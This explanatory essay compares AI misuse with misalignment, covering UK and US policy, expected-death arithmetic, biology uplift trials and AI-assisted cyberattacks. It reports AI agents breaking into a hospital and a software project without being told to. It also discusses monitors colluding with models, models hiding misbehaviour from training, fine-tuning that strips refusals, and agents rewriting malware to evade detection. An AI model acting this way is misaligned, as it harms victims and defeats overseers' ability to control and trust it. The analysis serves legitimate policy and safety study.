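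In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) asked the US government to test general chatbots and biological design tools, which are AI models built for tasks such as designing proteins. CSIS also warned that proposed budget cuts threatened the agencies that would do the testing. The paper covers only bioterrorism, so it doesn't show how CSIS would rank that danger against loss of control over AI.

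By September 2026, analysts had more evidence of actual misuse. Anthropic published a report on people who had tried to use its models for harmful purposes, and David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed it. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he wrote that the debate was no longer about whether anyone would try, and stressed that "this is not a story about AI systems running amok." He was encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted each case, and he thought the risks manageable as long as safeguards kept improving.

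The report was about malicious customers, so it could hardly have been that story, and it is no evidence against misalignment. It also covers only the attempts that Anthropic noticed on its own models. The biological cases involved researchers whose work could have had a peaceful or a harmful use, and Anthropic said the two are often difficult to tell apart, a problem Matheny described in 2023. The report shows that people make risky requests, but it is much weaker evidence that any of them wanted to start an epidemic. Stiefel did not rank the dangers, and he noted that the report did not address recent claims that an AI catastrophe was close.

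### The UK institute changes its name

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new team and the Home Office would jointly study criminal misuse, and the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. The release did not mention loss of control.

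Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was turning from safety to national security. The institute most clearly gave up work on bias and freedom of speech. That matters a great deal to people who worry about unfair decisions by AI, but it has little bearing on whether the institute studies misalignment.

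Ten days after the announcement, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account. According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, that nobody yet knew their full extent, and that the country must not ignore them. He called the institute critical to this work. He listed misuse among "the security risks of today" and risks from the models among "the risks of tomorrow", roughly the order Amodei gave the US Senate in 2023. So the British government treated misuse as the more immediate risk and emphasised it in its publicity, but kept loss of control within the institute's remit. The institute has continued to work on loss of control, and in October 2026 it published an investigation of a model that had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own tests.

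### What the US government tests for

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's instruction to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

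The word "demonstrable" gives misuse priority over misalignment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor's word "speculative" does. Officials can point to hackers and to past attempts at biological attack, but in June 2025 they had no comparable history of AI systems escaping control. The words "such as" left some room for other risks. But requiring a danger to be demonstrable first works badly when it might be irreversible the first time it happens.

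The US government made hacking the centre of its policy on the most capable AI models when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In the order, he refused to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

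Under the order, a small group of security agencies designs classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold, and the government then asks their developers for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the agencies keep the final decision.

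A test of hacking ability is useful against misalignment too, because a model that cannot break into a hospital's computers cannot do so on its own initiative. But finding out whether a capable model would attack without instructions takes a different kind of test. Testing before release also works better against misuse, because criminals generally get to use a model only after its release, whereas a misaligned model could do damage while its developer is still testing it.

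The order's instructions to prosecutors also focus on human culprits. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the attorney general must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. That would cover the extortionist who ordered an attack on a hospital, but probably not the research firm whose agent broke in without being told to, since the firm had no criminal purpose.

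The White House finished the testing framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies without anyone telling them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described it as a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. So the framework still concentrated on ability, although the problem in the recent incidents had been the models' behaviour. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had not published the framework. By then, security think tanks were writing more directly about control. Later that month, Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that the most advanced AI was exposing the limits of existing tests.

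The next White House measure, an accord on AI safety practices that six companies signed on 29 September, was broader. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, but an auditor examining a company's controls could look for misaligned models as well as malicious users.

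Meanwhile the government's own testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was losing independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how much of its testing, if any, concerns loss of control.

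## Where the arguments differ: timing, severity and remedies

People who warn about AI misuse disagree about how to respond to it. Matheny wants to keep American technology out of adversaries' hands, Amodei wants companies to put safeguards on their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that attempts to keep AI away from anyone will mostly fail. The table compares six positions, including some that stress misuse without ranking it first.

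| Who | How capable AI becomes | Whether it obeys | Attackers feared | Measure used for ranking | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ever more capable, but slow to change society | People keep control by limiting its power | Fraudsters, hackers, terrorists | Strength of the evidence | General resilience |
| Barak | Very capable, perhaps within a decade | Mostly; its failures stay related to the task | Terrorists, hostile states, over-powerful officials | None; he expects a mix of causes | Resilience and wide access, with model safeguards to buy time |
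| Amodei | Better than Nobel Prize winners, possibly by 2027 | Uncertain | Lone killers and small groups; governments seizing power | Imminence and severity in 2023; no overall ranking in 2026 | Safeguards on models, with compulsory tests |
| Altman | Superintelligent | Probably | A hostile state | Apparently likelihood | Defenders with equally strong AI (implied) |
| Matheny | No long-term forecast | Hardly discussed | Hostile states, terrorists | None | Denial of access, and better intelligence on rivals |
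| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Far beyond people, if AI automates AI research | Not if that process starts at full speed | Rival states, terrorists | None | Denial of access, and threats of sabotage |

Altman puts misuse ahead of misalignment, as Amodei did in 2023, and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse the better-supported danger. But Altman's premises contradict theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor discount a takeover because they expect people to keep AI's power limited, while Altman expects superintelligence and worries more about who will own it than about losing control of it.

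If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no country will get an AI system so far ahead of everyone else's that it can bring down a power grid before the defenders react, which rules out most of Altman's worst case. If Altman is right, they are wrong that AI won't do much better than people who use AI, which is their main reason for thinking that people will stay in control. Because the two arguments conflict, they shouldn't count as independent support for the same conclusion.

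The argument that misuse is the greater danger whether AI stays limited or becomes powerful and obedient would be good if those were the only possibilities, but AI could also become very powerful and not reliably obey. People who fear misalignment expect this third outcome, so the argument needs a separate reason to think it unlikely. Barak's idea of bounded misalignment is the most developed attempt to give one, though he offers no guarantee.

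Fast progress in AI capabilities would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view but would not affect Altman's ranking. Evidence that AI systems disobey people would count against his ranking, while Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a fair amount of disobedience, provided that people catch it before the system has much power.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses AI to kill 10 million people, and a 0.1% chance that a misaligned AI system kills all 8 billion people on Earth. Misuse is then ten times as likely. To get expected deaths, multiply each chance by the number of people killed:

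- Misuse: 0.01 × 10 million = 100,000 expected deaths a year
- Misalignment: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths a year

By this measure misalignment is 80 times as bad. The two are equally bad when the yearly chance of misalignment, *p*, satisfies *p* × 8 billion = 100,000, which gives *p* = 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. Anyone who accepts the other numbers and ranks the dangers by expected deaths has to believe the chance is lower than this to put misuse first.

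Timing can reverse which danger causes more expected deaths. Suppose that no AI system will be able to take over for the next five years, and that the 0.1% yearly risk begins after that. Over the five years, misuse causes 500,000 expected deaths and misalignment none. But misalignment adds 8 million in the sixth year alone, and after ten years the totals are 1 million for misuse and 40 million for misalignment. (This ignores the small chance that a catastrophe in one year changes the risk in the next.) Even within the first five years, misuse causes more expected deaths only if the misalignment risk is absent for almost the entire period, because at 0.1% a year misalignment would reach 500,000 in about 23 days.

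A delay matters more when the yearly figures are close. If the yearly chance of misalignment is 0.002%, it causes 160,000 expected deaths a year, more than misuse does. If that risk begins after two years, the remaining three years add up to 480,000 deaths, slightly fewer than the 500,000 from five years of misuse. In both examples, misuse ranks first only because the count stops after five years. Stopping there is sensible if work on misalignment can wait until the danger is near, but not if the defences take five years to develop.

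The result also depends heavily on assuming that misuse kills 10 million people. If misuse could kill everyone, as Amodei fears mirror life might, the two dangers would be equally severe and the more likely one would rank first. This is probably the best defense of ranking misuse first by expected deaths, but it relies on the most speculative part of the case about biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject using probability estimates to rank the dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the car accidents that insurers count, or a precise model, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, two forecasters who put the yearly chance of misalignment at 0.1% and 0.001% would rank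 the dangers in opposite orders, and nobody could show which was right.

This is a strong objection to using such sums to set policy, but it doesn't support ranking misuse first. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to count either, so the 1% is no better grounded than the 0.1%. Misalignment can still rank first for someone who considers it speculative. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the true risk from misalignment is zero and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 0.1% a year. The average is 0.005% a year, still four times the break-even figure. To put misuse first, this person would have to be almost 99% sure that the risk from misalignment is zero, or rank the two dangers by something other than expected deaths.

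### When misuse and misalignment merge

The example assumes that every death results from either misuse or misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed giving up that distinction. When AI was only a tool, a person carried out the attack with its help. Once AI systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself. Ngo argued that misuse then looks identical in many ways to misalignment "except for the very first bit". For instance, the extortionist's agent and the research firm's agent may break into the hospital by the same steps, and someone watching its network could not tell them apart.

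Ngo argued that much of the technical work is the same too. Monitoring an AI system for misalignment takes many of the same tools as monitoring its users for misuse. Finding a model with a hidden goal is much like finding one in which a saboteur has planted a hidden trigger, because both behave well until some input drastically changes their behaviour. Researchers also worry that AI systems might send each other secret messages that set off bad behaviour. This resembles jailbreaking, in which a person words a request so that a model ignores its safety training.

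Ngo's argument about policy is a stronger objection to ranking misuse as a single danger. If terrorists are the main biological weapons threat, publishing a powerful model is dangerous. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Ngo said more open models might be better against states because they help the defenders. Misalignment varies as widely. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a company has released to a million people or that an army uses throughout its forces.

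Ngo would instead sort threats by scale. He defines a "misaligned coalition" as a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, and he thinks defenders usually needn't know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. Small coalitions, such as terrorist groups, are a reason to worry about AI spreading too widely, while large ones are a reason to worry about too few people controlling it. He feared that people who work on AI safety would split into two political camps over these two concerns, and wanted a single description of the problem that covered both.

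The definition leaves out cases like that of the research firm's agent, which broke into the hospital to meet a deadline. Neither the agent nor the firm was trying to seize power. Still, people who fear terrorists and people who fear coups both fear misuse, so scale explains their policy dispute better than intent does.

Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already described a future in which no single label fits. A businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that will make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The AI systems eventually spend all the world's resources on keeping 21st-century companies nominally successful. This looks like misuse because Bob knowingly chose it, and like misalignment because the strange goal was the AI's, while from the lawmakers' point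 of view it may have been an accident. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* similarly objects that the word "misuse" suggests malicious intent, when hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

The best reply is that intent still determines whom society can deter and which safeguards will work. Shah and colleagues keep misuse and misalignment apart for this reason. They point out that societies prevent deliberate mass harm partly by making it impossible, as when police stop an attack in time, and partly by deterring attackers with the threat of prison. An extortionist who thinks an AI company will report him may give up. Nobody can imprison a model, and penalising it during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping.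 A heavy tax on his AI system might deter even Bob from buying it, but it would not change the system's goal.

The safeguards also differ. Checking customers' identities and limiting the strongest models to approved users could stop the extortionist, but the research firm would pass every check. Its agent needed tighter limits on what it could do without asking. Monitoring an AI system is also harder than monitoring human customers, because an AI monitor might collude with the system. It would have no such reason to protect the customers unless it was also misaligned.

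Ngo's point about shared work still holds despite this reply. Shah and colleagues test defences against misuse by having a team pose as malicious users. To test defences against misalignment, they would have the team train or instruct the model itself to attempt harm, which they describe as an extension of the first test. They also accept that real cases can combine misuse and misalignment, such as when a misaligned AI system persuades a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. They would use both sets of defences in such cases.

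The distinction between misuse and misalignment is useful for choosing defences but less reliable for ranking dangers. If a terrorist tells an agent without safeguards to survive and spread, and it later kills far more people than he intended, those deaths could be counted as either misuse or misalignment. Someone who counts them all as misuse could rank misuse as the larger danger while agreeing with everyone else about what is likely to happen.

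### Remedies that conflict

The remedies in the table depend on how soon powerful AI will arrive, as well as on who might attack. In January 2026 Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" could be as little as one to two years away. General resilience probably takes longer than that to build, but a company can put a safeguard on its own model in the meantime. If the changes AI brings take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society will have far more time to build resilience.

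However, experts who forecast short timelines don't necessarily favour drastic policy. Amodei wants governments to start with limited rules that impose as little burden as possible, because rules often backfire and sceptics about the risks may turn out to be right. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but would wait for more specific evidence of danger.

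Denying adversaries access makes most sense to people who expect AI to become powerful suddenly. If a country can turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, preventing a rival from getting that lead is worth almost any sacrifice. If AI changes the world slowly, a few months are useful mainly for installing better defences. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan can regard chip export controls as a modest measure and still doubt that the controls will keep dangerous abilities from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent shows that governments can overestimate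 the danger of a technology, but the comparison is limited because encryption could not help anyone start an epidemic.

Restricting access also concentrates power, so Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, sees a conflict between control and distribution. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same conflict between protecting against misuse and protecting against misalignment. Limiting powerful AI to a few organisations might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would also leave many users dependent on the same models. A flaw in one model could affect all its users, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Publishing models spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain.

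Some remedies largely avoid the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, all of which they think would help however AI develops. They also expect secure infrastructure to be the main defence against both misalignment and misuse. A better-protected hospital network might have kept out both agents. The ranking of the two dangers matters much less to someone who relies on defences like these, because they would fund the same measures either way. It matters most to people who must choose between remedies that reduce one danger but worsen the other.

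Work on alignment may be one of those remedies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an attacker can hardly carry out a complicated plan with an AI system that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so methods that make it reliable also make it more useful to attackers. One such method, training a model on ratings of its answers, usually also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can remove the refusals and leave the model helpful. Another method changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the model's owner could use the same technique to make it less honest. Alignment research also aims to ensure that people can always correct an AI system's goals, which would let whoever controls the system give it worse ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their argument on reasoning about a few current methods, not on a measured rise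 in attacks, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They see less of a conflict in work that keeps a model's behaviour stable when users try to trick it, and in rules that slow the race between developers, which could reduce both dangers. They do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment, because even a method that makes misuse more likely may be worth using if it prevents enough harm from misalignment.

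## Does AI make attackers more dangerous? The evidence

The case for putting misuse first depends on AI letting attackers do things they otherwise could not. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with other tools. A chatbot that explains virology well provides little uplift if the same person could have learned as much from a search engine and a week of reading. In biology, researchers have measured uplift by experiment, giving AI to some people and only the internet to others. In cybersecurity, much of the evidence comes from real attacks, where nobody knows what the attackers would have managed without AI.

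### Plans on paper

The earliest experiments asked people to plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one that RAND ran in 2023. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND recruited 15 teams of three, gave them all internet access and asked each to plan for one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. AI CERTs reports that the teams had up to 80 hours and that plans made with AI scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. With so few teams, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

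OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. According to VentureBeat, its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then tested them on the stages of creating a biological threat. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

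RAND announced that chatbots did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans. The same objection applies to later experiments in which AI did improve the plans.

By mid-2025, AI was making attackers more dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

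The course notes *Dual-Use Risk* put the gain in Anthropic's acquisition trial at 2.53 times. This is close to Amodei's statement that AI might be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in several areas, and he may have had this trial in mind. If so, the figure doesn't quite support him, because a plan that scores two and a half times as high is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work. If both the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring plan would fail in practice, the uplift is nil, and if only the higher-scoring one would work, the uplift is far more than 2.5 times.

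### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory experiment in 2024, in which eight people attempted fairly basic procedures. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A much bigger trial followed, funded by the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic sponsors such research.

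*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

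Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Nobody told the participants which procedures or materials to use. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

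The AI group did better on most of the more detailed measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

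Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it, but it probably doesn't triple it.

The main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Given how few people in the internet group actually completed them, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the lower end of Amodei's estimate.

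Small gains might also multiply over a long project. If AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent steps, the novice would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together, but the range of 0.69 to 2.35 is too wide to show whether the gains multiply.

The trial does count against confident predictions of large uplift. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who finished, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. They overestimated both groups.

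### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

| Study | What people did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 models | 15 teams of three planned an attack | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students answered questions | Internet only | Mild uplift at most, inconclusive |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | Eight people carried out basic laboratory work | Internet only | No sign of uplift |
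| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | Participants planned how to acquire a weapon | Internet only | Much better plans |
| Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models | 153 novices carried out five laboratory tasks | Internet only | No significant difference in finishing the core tasks |

The last two trials used models from about the same time but tested different parts of the job, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic's participants had to work out how someone would acquire a weapon. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work and provided the materials and a working laboratory, so their participants didn't have to arrange either. AI could help a good deal with the planning and only a little with the laboratory work.

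Another reason is that experts write the questions in most biology tests of AI, and they use expert terms. A specialist who puts the same question to a model can tell a good answer from a bad one and work out what to ask next, but a novice often can't. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

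Some laboratory skills, such as recognizing healthy cells, are also easier to learn from video than from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Perhaps the participants didn't use the models well. All of them had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Still, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

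The results are also a problem for sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor count hands-on skill among the barriers to making a weapon, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. At least part of the barrier is therefore lower than many people assumed, with or without AI. Assembling DNA and producing the virus, though, were much harder than the researchers had expected.

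### From mid-2025 models to late 2026

Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the most harm that the best models could do. AI has also improved a lot since the trial, partly in the skills that held the novices back. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, describes a test in which models had two hours to analyse a set of RNA sequences and design better ones. Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On a written virology test, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

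Other weaknesses remain, and they would hinder novices most. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found quantities in its answers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that were guesses. Its answers also described practical obstacles as unimportant until someone objected. Users who knew enough to object caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

So the trial probably underestimates how much an unrestricted late-2026 model could help a novice. Nobody can tell by how much from written tests, because the mid-2025 models already beat experts on such tests and the novices who used them still mostly failed. The participants used models without biology filters, whereas a real attacker today would have to get past the filters, steal a model or settle for an open-weight one.

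Filters can also fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A risk estimate based only on what a model can do when its safeguards work would miss such lapses.

### How the companies rate their models

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new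 weapon of this kind.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 abilities, the lower threshold, but judges that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. CB-1 status is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds.

OpenAI has reasoned in the same way. In June 2025 its executives expected that its models would soon reach the "high" level for biology in the company's framework, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as having reached that level, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice.

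When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a stronger claim of danger than any of the novice experiments supports, and it concerns a different kind of attacker.

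Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion to assess Mythos 5.1. It asked specialists in biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic's science fellows, who were less specialised, also tried to design a new agent with the model's help, but their plans had serious gaps and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible.

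Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model. Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

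Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but objects that Anthropic never said what result would have put it above. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump before it happened. His criticism is fair, because a threshold that depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist leaves a lot to the judgment of the company that wants to sell the model.

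### Cyberattacks

The gap between knowing how to attack and doing it is much smaller in hacking than in laboratory work, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, identify what went wrong and try again. A novice in a laboratory has to follow a model's advice by hand, then wait days to find out whether it worked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that Stiefel welcomed, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and kept rewriting the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups by learning to recognise their tools, because even skilled people took a long time to build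 new ones. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders.

Criminals used AI in similar ways. Anthropic disrupted several hacking groups that it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One hacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, the attackers started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another group claimed that it could control the current of electric-car chargers in people's homes.

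People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* says they often oversaw the operations rather than carrying them out themselves. CyberScoop summarised the report as saying that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware, the most common use. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users were distinguished by how well they coordinated AI systems to carry out an attack, and no longer by their technical skill.

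These reports have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift the way the biology trials do. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had capable AI agents, and Russian intelligence services already had plenty of hackers. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is an expert judgment. The company also chose the most notable cases, which it says are not typical misuse. But the reports describe attacks on real victims, and in that respect the evidence on hacking is much stronger than the evidence on biology.

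The ratings of AI models point the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its next model had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the one above "high". OpenAI considers a model critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, met the critical threshold. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had given models the lower rating largely because they could not rule out that the models deserved it.

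### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI models that can find software flaws can help both attackers and the software's owners. Which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly the owners can fix the flaws. Clubic reported in November 2026 that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

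The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the total number of flaws has grown sharply. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400. The same share of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, would be fewer than 700. So the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled, although each newly discovered flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before. Attackers may also exploit more of the 2026 flaws later.

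Repairs are falling behind the discovery of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had been fixed. Maintainers may have had little time to act on some of the reports, and many of the flaws may be minor.

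Barak's hope that AI will make secure software cheap depends on flaws getting fixed faster. AI has made flaws easy to find and can often write the repair, but somebody still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything and persuade thousands of users to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue from history that tools for finding flaws ended up helping defenders more than attackers, and this could happen again once the backlog of unfixed flaws clears. For now, the evidence better fits the period of disruption that, in their account, came before defenders caught up.

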